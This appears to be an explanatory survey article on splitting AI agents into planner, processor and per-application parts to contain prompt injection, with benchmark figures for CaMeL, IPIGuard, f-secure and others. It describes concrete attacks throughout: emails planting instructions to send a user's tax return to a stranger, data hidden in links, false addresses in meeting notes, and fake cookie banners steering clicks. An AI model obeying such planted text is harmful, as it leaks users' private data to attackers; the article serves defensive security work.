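# Vertical and horizontal privilege separation in AI agents

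## Why agents are split into parts, and the two ways to split them

Privilege separation is a computer security technique that divides a program into parts and gives each part only some of the program's authority, so an attacker who takes over one part does not get the rest. Operating systems, web browsers and phones rely on it. Researchers now apply it to AI agents too, because the model that decides what an agent does next also reads text from strangers.

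An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools to carry out a user's task. A tool is a software function, such as one that searches an inbox, sends an email or runs a command. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent works out from this one-sentence request that it needs an email search, some retrieval and a write to the disk.

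### How one email can reach every tool

At each step of the loop, the model reads its context, which is all the text it is given before it produces its next output. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) lists the contents as the developer's standing instructions with the list of tools, the user's request, every tool call so far and every result. The model then outputs either another tool call or a final answer. If it outputs a tool call, the surrounding software runs the tool, appends the result to the context and gives the longer context back to the model.

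In this loop, tool results and the user's request are the same kind of input. The model produces a likely continuation of everything it has read, and any part of that text can affect the continuation. In conventional software, a processor can mark a region of memory as non-executable, so that whatever an attacker writes there never runs as code. A language model has no equivalent way to mark text as data rather than instructions.

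Suppose an assistant has access to two applications, an email account where it can read and send mail and a cloud drive where it can search and open files. The user asks for a summary of the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains a paragraph telling the assistant to find the user's tax return on the drive and email it to a certain address. The email tool returns the message, the software appends it to the context, and the model reads the paragraph alongside the user's request. If the model follows the paragraph's instructions, it searches the drive and then emails the tax return to that address.

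This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads and the model follows them. The stranger needed no password for the drive, only the ability to send an email. An agent's privilege is the set of tools it may call and the data it may read, and by default instructions anywhere in its context can lead the agent to use any of them. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, compares this to an operating system in which every instruction runs in kernel mode, the processor's most trusted state.

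Attacks like this have worked on real products. Christodorescu and colleagues describe one against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The attacker sent a message with a hidden prompt. When the user made an ordinary request, like asking for a summary, the prompt made Copilot search for sensitive material such as emails and encode what it found in a harmless-looking link. When the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, EchoLeak, in which a malicious document in a company email led to the theft of user data without a click.

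Training a model to ignore instructions that arrive in tool results can make an agent more robust, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will ignore them, and security engineers want a guarantee. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a guard correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can still search for the other 1%. Agents also have to follow some of the instructions they find in outside text, such as a tool's documentation. An agent summarising one bug report may discover that the report depends on another and sensibly read both. Whether a new instruction is an attack depends on who wrote it and how far it departs from what the user wanted, and current agents have no reliable record of who wrote what.

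Even perfect detection of planted commands would not stop every attack. The Prompt Flow Integrity paper by Kim and colleagues distinguishes prompt injection from what it calls data injection, where the attacker's text doesn't order the agent to do anything. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and the search returns a fake guide. Its commands install malware, but one expects commands in an installation guide. The attacker has changed the control flow, meaning which tools run and in what order. In a milder case, the user asks for a news summary by email, and a phishing link in the news ends up in the message. The agent calls the right tools, and the attacker has changed only the data flow, meaning the values passed to those tools. A design can protect one of these flows and leave the other unprotected.

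A more pessimistic approach is therefore appealing. It is to assume that any model instance that reads untrusted text may obey it, and to design the system so that obeying it does little harm.

### Least privilege in ordinary software

The underlying rule is older than the internet. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out the principle of least privilege: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. The point is to limit what an accident or an error can damage. (Their paper also has a principle called "separation of privilege", which is something else, a lock that needs two keys. Privilege separation in the modern sense is closer to least privilege, applied to the parts of one program.)

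By this rule, an assistant summarising the morning's mail should be able to read mail but not open the drive or send anything. If the user then asks it to send a colleague a file from the drive, it needs to do both. Permissions are therefore harder to set for agents than for ordinary applications. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can declare its permissions once, whereas the permissions an agent should have depend on what the user has just asked for. Splitting the agent into parts with fixed, smaller privileges is one way to work around this difficulty, though it does not remove it.

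Ordinary software offers two precedents for splitting an agent. The first is a split into privilege levels. The processor runs the operating system's kernel in a privileged mode and everything else in user mode, and a user program that needs the hardware must call the kernel through a fixed set of entry points.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, built the same arrangement inside a single application, OpenSSH, which lets people log in to a remote computer. OpenSSH has to accept traffic from anyone on the network, and it needs superuser rights, meaning full control of the machine, for a few operations. In earlier versions one process did both jobs, so a bug in the packet-handling code could give a stranger full control. The redesign gives each connection a privileged monitor and an unprivileged child process that handles all the network traffic. Before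 login, the child runs under an otherwise unused user ID and can access only an empty directory in the file system. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor, which checks the request against a short table of what the protocol allows at that stage and shuts down if the request is not listed.

Much of the security comes from how narrow those requests are. For instance, the child can ask the monitor for a signature but never receives the server's private signing key. After the split, about two thirds of the code, counting libraries, ran without special privilege. Provos and colleagues reviewed earlier holes in OpenSSH, including an integer overflow in packet handling and a flaw in a compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found, and concluded that the split would have contained them. The split also contained holes that nobody knew of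 when they wrote the code. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds after the split, compared with 0.775 before. Splitting an agent is unlikely to give as much protection for so little slowdown, because its parts often need to exchange free text, while the monitor and the child exchange small messages of fixed types.

The other precedent is a split into parallel compartments. A bank's website and a gossip site need much the same rights from a browser, but neither should see the other's data. Earlier browsers that ran several processes could still place different sites in the same renderer, the process that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen. Anyone who took over that renderer could then reach data from every site in it. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google changed Chrome so that each renderer process holds documents from only one site.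 Chrome has isolated all sites by default on desktop computers since version 67. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* assumes that the attacker already runs arbitrary code inside a renderer, and agent designers now make a similarly pessimistic assumption about models.

Phones isolate apps in a similar way. Android gives each app its own user ID and process, and the kernel stops one app from reading another's data, according to Android's *Application Sandbox* documentation. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, every third-party app runs in a sandbox and can access information outside its own only through services the operating system provides.

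None of these systems is completely flat. The renderers sit side by side, but a more trusted browser process controls which cookies each may have. Phone apps are arranged the same way above a kernel. Compartments that have to cooperate need a trusted component between them, and this is also true of the compartments in an agent.

### Vertical and horizontal separation

The survey by Kim and colleagues, published in March 2026, applies both precedents to agents and gives them the names used here. It covers 128 papers on agent security up to October 2025, so it omits newer designs.

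Vertical separation divides an agent into ranked levels and shields the components with more authority from untrusted input. Usually, a planner decides which tools to call, and a processor below it reads the tool results but cannot call anything consequential. Some papers call them the privileged LLM (large language model) and the quarantined LLM. A less common form ranks components by what they may know. A trusted data minimiser decides how much of the user's stored data to pass down to the component that deals with outsiders.

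Horizontal separation divides an agent into components of equal rank, each with its own tools and data. There is typically one agent per application or function. For example, an email agent has access to the inbox and a drive agent has access to the files.

The survey places these systems under each heading:

| Direction | The parts | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | A planner of tool calls above a processor of tool results | CaMeL, FIDES, f-secure, Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), IPIGuard, DRIFT |
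| Vertical | A data minimiser above a component that handles untrusted data | AirGapAgent |
| Horizontal | Agents side by side, one per application or function | IsolateGPT, ACE |

The survey classifies designs by scope as well as direction. Scope is what the designer splits, which can be the model, the memory or the environment. CaMeL, FIDES, f-secure and PFI split the model, so that planning tool calls and reading their results are separate jobs. AirGapAgent splits the memory, so that the exposed component never holds the sensitive data. The environment is the files, services and credentials that the tools act on, and a designer can divide it with sandboxes, containers and separate access tokens. IsolateGPT, ACE and PFI all split the environment, so PFI appears under two scopes.

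It matters whether a split separates only the model instances' contexts or also their access to the environment. If two instances have separate contexts but share one access token for the drive, only the surrounding software stops the wrong one from using it. When the split extends to the environment, the processor has no token to misuse.

Vertical and horizontal splits protect the email and drive assistant in different ways. Under a vertical split, the planner receives the user's request for a summary and chooses to fetch the morning's mail. The processor reads the stranger's message and may be manipulated by it, but it has no tool for opening the drive or sending mail, so the worst it can do directly is write a bad summary. The assistant is still vulnerable through whatever the processor sends back to the planner.

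Under a horizontal split, the email agent reads the message with access to all its email tools. If it obeys, it still cannot open the tax return, because only the drive agent can do that. The attacker would have to get a request to the drive agent and past any checks between the two agents. But the horizontal split would not stop the attack if the stranger had asked for the user's last ten emails, because reading and sending mail belong to the same application and the email agent can do both.

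That example favours the vertical split, but others favour the horizontal one. Attackers can plant instructions in a tool's name or description, which a planner has to read to plan. If one planner serves every application, a single malicious description may influence all of them. Confining each application's descriptions to its own agent limits that influence. IsolateGPT starts from this concern, that installed applications may be hostile to one another.

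According to the survey, most designs address generic prompt injection in simplified environments, every split makes the agent somewhat less useful, and nobody has a general method for choosing the parts.

### The two test sets

Most measurements in later sections come from two collections of simulated attacks. Both use the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

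*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) has 1,054 test cases, which pair each of 17 user tools with each of 62 attacker instructions. The user tools fetch text that an outsider could have written, and the attacker instructions call for other tools. Thirty of the instructions do direct harm, such as unlocking a front door, and the other 32 tell the agent to read private data with one tool and email it out with another, much as in the tax return example. The test gives the agent a tool result containing the attacker's instruction and checks what it calls next, so the attack success rate does not measure whether the agent can finish the user's task.

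In InjecAgent's data-stealing cases, an agent built on GPT-4 fetched the private data in about 33% of valid responses. Once it had the data, it sent them to the attacker 98% of the time. GPT-4 is long out of date and these rates are weak evidence about current models, but they suggest that a designer deciding where to put a barrier should not count on the agent to stop between fetching the data and sending them.

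*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures both how useful agents are and how often attacks on them succeed. The agents work through multi-step tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace with an inbox, calendar and cloud drive; Slack; travel booking; and banking. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, checks the outcome and calculates three measures. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, utility under attack is the share it completes during an attack without the attack causing side effects, and the third measure is the attack success rate. An agent that refused to do anything would get a perfect security score on both test sets, but its low utility in AgentDojo would show that it was useless.

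The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 629 test cases, each pairing a task with an attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 such cases, so results from different years may not be based on the same ones. Researchers still use AgentDojo, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models through all four of its settings. Debenedetti and colleagues intended others to add attacks to it, because it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but fails against the next. A low success rate for the built-in attacks is therefore weaker evidence that a defence works than the same rate for an attacker who has studied the defence.

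## A planner that never reads untrusted text

The strictest vertical design keeps all untrusted text out of the planner's context. If the stranger's email never enters that context, nothing in the email can change which tools the planner calls. However, the planner then has to direct work on material it cannot read.

### The Dual LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a design that keeps untrusted text away from the planner. It uses two language models, the planner and the processor, and ordinary software that Willison calls the controller. The controller runs the tools, starts the processor when the planner's output calls for it, and stores the results.

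The planner refers to stored results through opaque variables, placeholders such as `$VAR1` that stand for pieces of untrusted text. The planner can write a placeholder into a command, and the controller swaps in the real text only when it carries out the command. This works like a mail merge, so the wording of the text doesn't affect the substitution.

Here is how the pattern handles the request to summarise the morning's messages, one of which contains the stranger's paragraph about the tax return.

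| What the planner reads | What the planner outputs | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Fetch this morning's emails and store them as `$VAR1` | Fetches the emails, including the stranger's, and stores the text |
| A notice that `$VAR1` is ready | Have the processor summarise `$VAR1` and store the answer as `$VAR2` | Puts the full text of the emails into the processor's prompt and stores what comes back |
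| A notice that `$VAR2` is ready | Show the user "Your messages, summarised:" and then `$VAR2` | Displays the sentence with the summary filled in |

Even if the processor follows instructions in the stranger's paragraph, the planner's context is identical to what it would be if the stranger had written nothing harmful.

Willison points out that an attacker can also exploit the summary the user reads. The processor has the rest of the morning's mail in its prompt. It could hide private data from that mail in a link, as in the attack on Copilot, or write an image that sends the data to the attacker's server as soon as the assistant displays it. Willison would therefore restrict links and images to approved destinations. The processor could still write a summary that persuades the user to copy a block of scrambled text and paste it into a website.

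Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets the processor's output into the planner's context removes all of the protection. He allows the planner to see that output only when ordinary code can check it against a fixed list of categories.

### Planning first

Willison's post contained no measurements. Later systems implemented the idea, and they differ in how much of the plan they fix before any tool runs.

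*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes f-secure, a system whose planner writes one step at a time. Each step has the same five fields: its number, an instruction, the tool or model that will carry it out, the input, and the expected output. The input field can refer to an earlier step's result by number without containing the result. A rule-based executor then runs the step and gives the tool only the data the step lists.

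Between steps, a security monitor decides which results the planner may read. Every piece of information has a trusted or untrusted label, depending on its source. Anything made from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is. In one example, a user asks the system to append a file from an outside medical database to a file of clinical notes and send the merged file to a doctor. The outside file contains an instruction to send the merged file to an attacker. Because the merged file is labeled untrusted, the planner arranges to send it without reading it.

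The labels also let f-secure be more permissive than the Dual LLM pattern. Suppose a user asks the agent to read the emails about budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. Two of the emails come from colleagues and one from an attacker. The monitor passes the colleagues' emails to the planner, which can act on the figures in them, and withholds the attacker's. This is safe only if the labels are correct. In these tests the label depended on the sender, so if a colleague forwarded a stranger's email, the stranger's text would presumably reach the planner.

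Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee about the plan. Let *q* be the user's request and *π* a sequence of steps. Let *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ be two versions of all the information the system can reach, identical in everything trusted and different in any way at all in what is untrusted. Then

Pr[*π* | *q*, *Q*₁] = Pr[*π* | *q*, *Q*₂].

An attacker can rewrite every untrusted document without changing the probability of any plan. The proof goes through the plan step by step. At each step, the planner's input consists only of the request, the earlier steps and trusted results, and nothing derived from untrusted data can be labeled trusted. The proof treats the models as black boxes, so it doesn't depend on how well they resist manipulation. It covers only the choice of steps, not the data those steps handle.

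*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) commits to more in advance by having the planner draw up a graph of the whole task before any tool runs. Each node is a tool call, and an arrow from one node to another means the second call needs the first one's result. The planner marks any argument it can't yet know as unknown. The agent then works through the graph in order and fills in the unknowns from the results.

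A completely fixed graph fails at some ordinary tasks. For instance, a message may refer to a web page that the agent needs to open but that wasn't in the plan. IPIGuard therefore lets the agent add read-only calls during execution. This raised the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o-mini solved from 52.6% to 65.0%.

An and colleagues argue that these extra reads are harmless even if an attacker triggers them, and they say that visiting websites the attacker chooses has no real-world impact. This seems too generous. Opening a web page sends its address to whoever runs the server, and Willison had already warned that an agent holding private data can put that data in the address. A tool that doesn't change the user's files can therefore still send data out.

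IPIGuard is also less strict than it appears, because the model that fills in the unknown arguments reads the raw tool results. This model cannot add a payment to the plan, but if the user's task already includes one, an instruction in a tool result may lead it to fill in the wrong payee. An and colleagues try to prevent this by prompting the model to turn any instruction it finds into a separate tool call. The software returns a fake success message for that call instead of running it. Because the planted instruction then appears to have been carried out, the model more often fills in the payee the user intended. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, this cut the attack success rate from 4.8% to 0.6%. However, this defense relies on how models tend to behave, whereas ordinary code enforces the graph.

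Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025) explains how it builds on his own pattern in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The planner writes code in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request and the tool descriptions. A custom interpreter then runs the code piece by piece. The opaque variables are now the program's variables.

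A program can contain conditions and loops, so it can handle more situations than a fixed list of calls. For the budget request, the program could have the processor extract the figure from each email, then send the notification if any figure is over $1,000. The planner never receives the figures, but it has to write the code that handles each tool's output without having seen any. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL performed reasonably only after they added a full description of the output format to every tool.

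The split can also improve privacy. Extracting an address from an email is easier than planning, so the processor can be a small model on the user's own machine. The company that runs the planner then never receives the emails.

### An attack that leaves the plan unchanged

Consider a request that Willison takes from the CaMeL paper. The user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the name of the document. The planner might write this program:

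```python
notes = search_drive("notes from last meeting with Bob")
address = processor("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title = processor("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = open_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an attacker can edit the notes and adds a line that gives the attacker's address as Bob's. The processor returns that address, and the program sends the document to the attacker. The control flow is still exactly what the planner wrote, but the attacker has changed one value in the data flow by using a false statement rather than an instruction.

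If an agent has to send something to an address it finds in untrusted text, whoever controls the text can choose the address. The Dual LLM pattern is open to this attack, and so is any system that protects only the choice of steps.

CaMeL's response is to attach capabilities to values. A capability in this system is a tag that records where a value came from and who may read it. The interpreter works out the tags as it runs the program. Since the processor derived `address` from `notes`, `address` inherits the record of where the notes came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter hands the arguments and their tags to a security policy, which is a short function in ordinary code. A simplified policy for sending attachments could be:

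```python
def may_send(to, attachment):
    return to in attachment.readers
```

Suppose the drive lists two people who may read the document, the user and bob@example.com. If the processor returns Bob's real address, the check passes and the email goes out. If it returns attacker@example.net, the check fails, and the interpreter can block the call or ask the user. No model has to recognise the false line in the notes. A policy can also depend on where a value came from. In Willison's example, the agent may email a known, trusted address freely but needs the user's approval to email an unknown one that the processor extracted from an email.

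An attacker could still get around this policy by changing the name of the document instead of the address. If Bob is allowed to read the substitute, the check passes and he gets the wrong file. The policy also causes false alarms. If nobody has yet given Bob access to the document on the drive, the policy blocks the email that the user asked for. Each false alarm asks the user for approval, and people who get many such requests tend to approve them without reading.

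Someone also has to write a policy for every consequential tool. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, point out that no method exists for deriving policies automatically, that most users are not experts in what a permission might expose, and that people differ in what they are willing to share. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, writes that he finds such rules hard to think through. Most users would therefore depend heavily on good defaults.

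The tags can also be wrong. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a criticism by Garby, Gordon and Sands, who found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies that run through conditions. For example, a program might set the recipient to Alice and change it to Bob if the processor finds the word "urgent" in an email. If the processor doesn't find the word, the recipient is still Alice and can keep its trusted tag, although the email's author decided the outcome. Garby and colleagues also found a leak in the way CaMeL retries failed programs. Whether a program fails can depend on a policy, and a policy can depend on private data, so a series of failures can reveal something about that data. Because of these problems, the implementation guarantees less than the design does, but they don't undermine the idea of tagging values.

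### What the tests found

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo to compare it with their own system. The table shows their CaMeL results beside earlier tests of f-secure and IPIGuard. All three rows come from tests on models that are now old.

| System and test | Model | Utility without and with the defence | Attack success without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
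| f-secure, InjecAgent (1,054 cases) | GPT-4 Turbo | InjecAgent does not measure it | 28.7%, 0% |
| IPIGuard, AgentDojo (97 tasks, 629 attacks) | GPT-4o-mini | 68.0%, 67.0% | 27.2%, 0.6% |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9%, 30.9% | 41.5%, 0% |

Wu and colleagues got the same 0% for f-secure with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and again with a stronger version of the attacks. This almost follows from the set-up, because they labelled every tool result in InjecAgent as untrusted, so the attacker's text never reached the planner. The result confirms that the software works as designed, but it doesn't measure how well the system would withstand a cleverer attacker.

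They tested usefulness separately, on small tasks such as typing a word with 26 tools, one for each letter, and answering questions from linked database tables. With GPT-4 Turbo, f-secure answered 95.2% of the database questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for an ordinary agent. But they labelled all tool results in these tests as trusted, so the planner could read everything. The figures therefore show that the structured steps do no harm, but not how much performance drops when text is withheld from the planner, which is the main objection to the design. The security checks took about a ten-thousandth of the time the model needed to write a step.

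IPIGuard lost almost no utility, partly because it gives freedom to the model that carries out the plan. It raised average input from 6,165 to 14,605 tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text) and tripled output. Average completion time rose from about 7 to 14 seconds.

In a test by Hu and colleagues, CaMeL stopped every attack but halved the number of completed tasks. They limited the planner to three attempts at a working program instead of the usual ten, and put the CaMeL paper's own figure at about 35%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result for an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks and blocked all 629 attacks.

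The loss in task success is smaller with better models. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of CaMeL agents, without security policies, on 112 tasks in industrial equipment management. CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A more capable planner probably writes programs that handle more of the situations that arise when they run.

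CaMeL's measured benefit has shrunk as well. Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacked cases on each model. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. With CaMeL in each agent, the average over all five models was 0.2%, and every success happened because one agent had copied untrusted text into another agent's instructions. With these results, the case for accepting CaMeL's restrictions when using a strong model rests on the threat from attackers who adapt, and on the value of a guarantee that does not depend on the model's behaviour. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and well known, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people found successful attacks against every frontier model tested.

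The guarantee may not need a planner that never reads untrusted text. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes an agent that also tracks where data may flow, but runs as a single ordinary loop with no separate planner. Its utility on AgentDojo was comparable to CaMeL's with the same models, and it blocked all but one attack. The test counted that attack as successful because the agent quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel, although the agent had booked the right one.

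### Agents that operate a screen

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and outputting clicks and keystrokes. They normally look at the screen before every action, and almost everything on it may be untrusted, so a planner that cannot see the screen seems a poor fit for them.

Foerster and colleagues extended CaMeL to these agents by having the planner write one large program that covers the situations the agent might encounter. The processor is a model that can read images. At each stage, the program has the processor describe the screen, checks the description against an expected condition, such as the presence of a cookie banner, then chooses a branch and acts. The average CaMeL program for AgentDojo had 52 lines and 5 tool calls. For screen tasks, the average was 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of the plan was fallbacks that did not run.

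Foerster and colleagues tested this system on OSWorld, a set of tasks in real desktop applications. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, it solved 31 of 109 tasks (28%) on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. They describe the second figure as keeping 57% of the undefended agent's performance, but in practice someone would have to know which of the five attempts had succeeded. The quality of the planner mattered far more than which model read the screen. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while a variant modelled on FIDES, which calls the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

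The attacker still cannot add an action to the program, but can influence which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. Nearly every web task includes a step that finds the cookie banner and clicks it away. The processor returns the advertisement's position for this step, and the click takes the agent to the attacker's site. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes a related attack in which a notice on a forum page supplies false coordinates for a button without changing the program.

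CaMeL's policies help little here. A policy can allow or block an email based on its recipient, but a click's position on the screen doesn't show whether it will log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. Foerster and colleagues instead tried comparing the processor's answer with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the answer. Their attacks got past both checks, and stricter versions flagged more harmless pages.

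*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) gives the planner somewhat more information. The planner receives a masked image of the screen and holds untrusted values only as variables. In one recorded run, it types a command that downloads a text editor plugin from an address that is partly a variable. Whoever controls that variable may control what the computer installs, so the data flow needs protection in this design too.

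### Requests that leave the action to the text

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much the user specifies. "Pay £50 to this account" states the action and all its details. "Pay the amount on this invoice" states the action but leaves the amount to the invoice, and the planner can pass the amount as an opaque variable without reading it. "Do what my landlord's email asks" leaves the action itself to the email, so a planner that cannot read the email cannot plan the task.

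Ma and colleagues report that attacks on existing defences also succeed most often on requests that leave the action open. The user has told the agent to take instructions from the text, so a planted instruction looks like part of the job. A strict planner that refuses these requests gives up the tasks that are hardest to protect by other means. An and colleagues argue that users should not make such requests at all, such as asking an agent to read a to-do list and pay the bills on it. That would be a demanding restriction, since working through a to-do list is one of the more natural uses of an assistant, and Ma and colleagues observe that people typically leave details to the agent.

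A planner can get around some of this by guessing. For the landlord's email, it could write one branch that pays the rent and another that puts an inspection in the calendar, and let the processor select the one that applies. Foerster and colleagues found that many tasks that seem to require constantly looking at the screen can be planned this way. But each extra branch is one more action that an attacker may be able to trigger. And if the landlord asks for something else, the program has no branch for it.

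Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues saw came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes only a tool's result revealed that another step was needed, and by then it was too late to add one. In other cases, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued because the planner had not written a check for this. An ordinary agent would at least have had the reply in its context.

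Fixing software from bug reports is an extreme case. Hu and colleagues took 232 reports from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems in public code, and planted instructions in them to write or delete a file. An undefended agent built on GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out 97.0% of the attacks. They split the agent so that one part could edit the code but received nothing from the part that read the report. This version carried out none of the attacks, but it also fixed none of the bugs, because the part that could edit the code had no description of them.

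## What the processor may send back to the planner

A planner cannot fix a bug if it receives no information from the bug report. Less strict vertical designs therefore let the processor send some information back. Receiving more information from untrusted text lets the planner complete more tasks, but it also gives whoever wrote the text more influence over the planner.

The notation that Hu and colleagues use in *Twin Agent* makes this trade-off easy to see. Let *T* be the trusted material an agent has, such as the user's request, *U* the untrusted material, such as a bug report, and *I* the record of what the agent has done so far. An undefended agent chooses its next action *A* from all three:

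*A* = *π*(*T*, *U*, *I*),

where *π* is the model. Strict separation uses two models, a planner *π*ₚ and a processor *π*ᵣ, each with its own trusted material and record:

*A* = *π*ₚ(*T*ₚ, ∅, *I*ₚ)

*u* = *π*ᵣ(*T*ᵣ, *U*, *I*ᵣ)

The strictest design replaces the undefended agent's *U* with the empty set ∅. The processor's output *u* is an opaque variable, which the planner cannot read. Looser designs replace ∅ with a single word, a few numbers, a short hint, or, under certain conditions, the whole text.

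The narrowest of these channels can be measured in bits. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for AI agents, gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports anyone can write. A separate program uses a fresh model with no file or network access to check whether each report describes a new fault in one component. The program reduces the model's reply to one of three predetermined words and passes only that word to the agent, which never reads the report itself. Each call therefore gives the report's author at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence over the agent, provided the call's timing and failures carry no extra information. With *k* options, the limit is log₂ *k* bits per call, and the bits add up over repeated calls.

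Some influence is unavoidable, so a security standard has to define how much is acceptable. The classical standard is noninterference, which for an agent means that nothing an attacker receives may depend on the user's private data. Dongol (2026) argues in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that this rules out useful agents, such as a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and runtime checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if attackers can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn from the reference agent. By this standard, an email that orders the assistant to send the calendar does no damage if an ordinary meeting request would have got the calendar too, but an email that makes the assistant include a password reset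 code does cause damage. The standard covers only leaks, not attacks such as deleting a file.

### Numbers, booleans and fixed choices

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026) let the processor return four types of value: whole numbers, decimal numbers, booleans (true or false), and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. They call a set of such values a handoff. The model provider's software forces the processor's output into this format, and any free text stays in opaque variables.

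A processor that can return only a boolean can't send the planner an instruction. Suppose the processor reports whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker who fully controls the processor can choose which of two prepared actions the planner takes, but can't make it do anything else, such as open a tax return. The same is true if the processor must choose its answer from a fixed list, provided the developer has checked every item on it.

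Numbers need more care, because a series of numbers can spell out a sentence. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for this reason. A single integer of unlimited size could also encode a sentence, so it seems sensible to limit each number's range too.

They tried the method on three agents that cannot do their job without learning something from untrusted text.

| Agent | Model | Utility without and with the defence | Attack success without and with the defence |
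|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, 500 requests | GPT-4o | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Calendar scheduling, 100 pairs of people | GPT-4o | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Bug fixing, 180 bug reports | GPT-5.2 | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

The shopping agent's processor gives each customer review two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The planner receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. In the test, the attacker added text to one review of the product the user wanted, claiming that the product was a banned substance and ordering the agent to leave the page. Even if the processor obeys such a review and scores it 0, one score rarely moves a median far. However, the test is weak evidence of how much usefulness an agent loses when reviews are reduced to numbers. The simulated shop had no reviews until the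 researchers generated some, and it scores agents on finding the product that matches the request, a task where reviews probably don't help much.

The calendar agent negotiates a meeting by email. Its processor turns the other person's messages into a list of time slots from a fixed set, and stores the meeting description in an opaque variable. The attacker answers every email by demanding the user's calendar, including the private event descriptions. The defence did not make the agent less useful here because negotiating a meeting time only requires choosing among slots.

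A bug report is harder to reduce to a form. The handoff for this agent contains one of about 50 bug categories, the expected size of the fix, and a list of suspicious places in the code. The processor gives each place as a file number, a first and last line, and a role, such as the suspected source of the bug. A second model, which never sees the report, writes three repair plans from the handoff and a clean copy of the code. A judge that has read the report then compares the plans, but it can return only the number of the best one.

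With all of this information, the agent fixed 45.0% of the bugs. In Hu and colleagues' test, which used the same model and a similar selection of bugs, an agent that received nothing from the report fixed none. A short list of numbers and categories was enough for the agent to reach about two thirds of the undefended agent's success rate. But Jacob and colleagues had to test extensively on a separate set of 52 bugs to find a format that worked, and a developer would have to repeat that work for each new kind of task.

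### Valid answers that are false

Restricting the type of an answer doesn't make the answer true, and Jacob and colleagues say that their method does not prevent deception. A stranger may get the processor to report a meeting request that doesn't exist, which would probably lead to an unwanted calendar entry. A wrong answer about whether a supplier has changed its bank details could lead the planner to pay a thief. The attacker controls one bit in both cases, and the damage depends on what the planner does with it.

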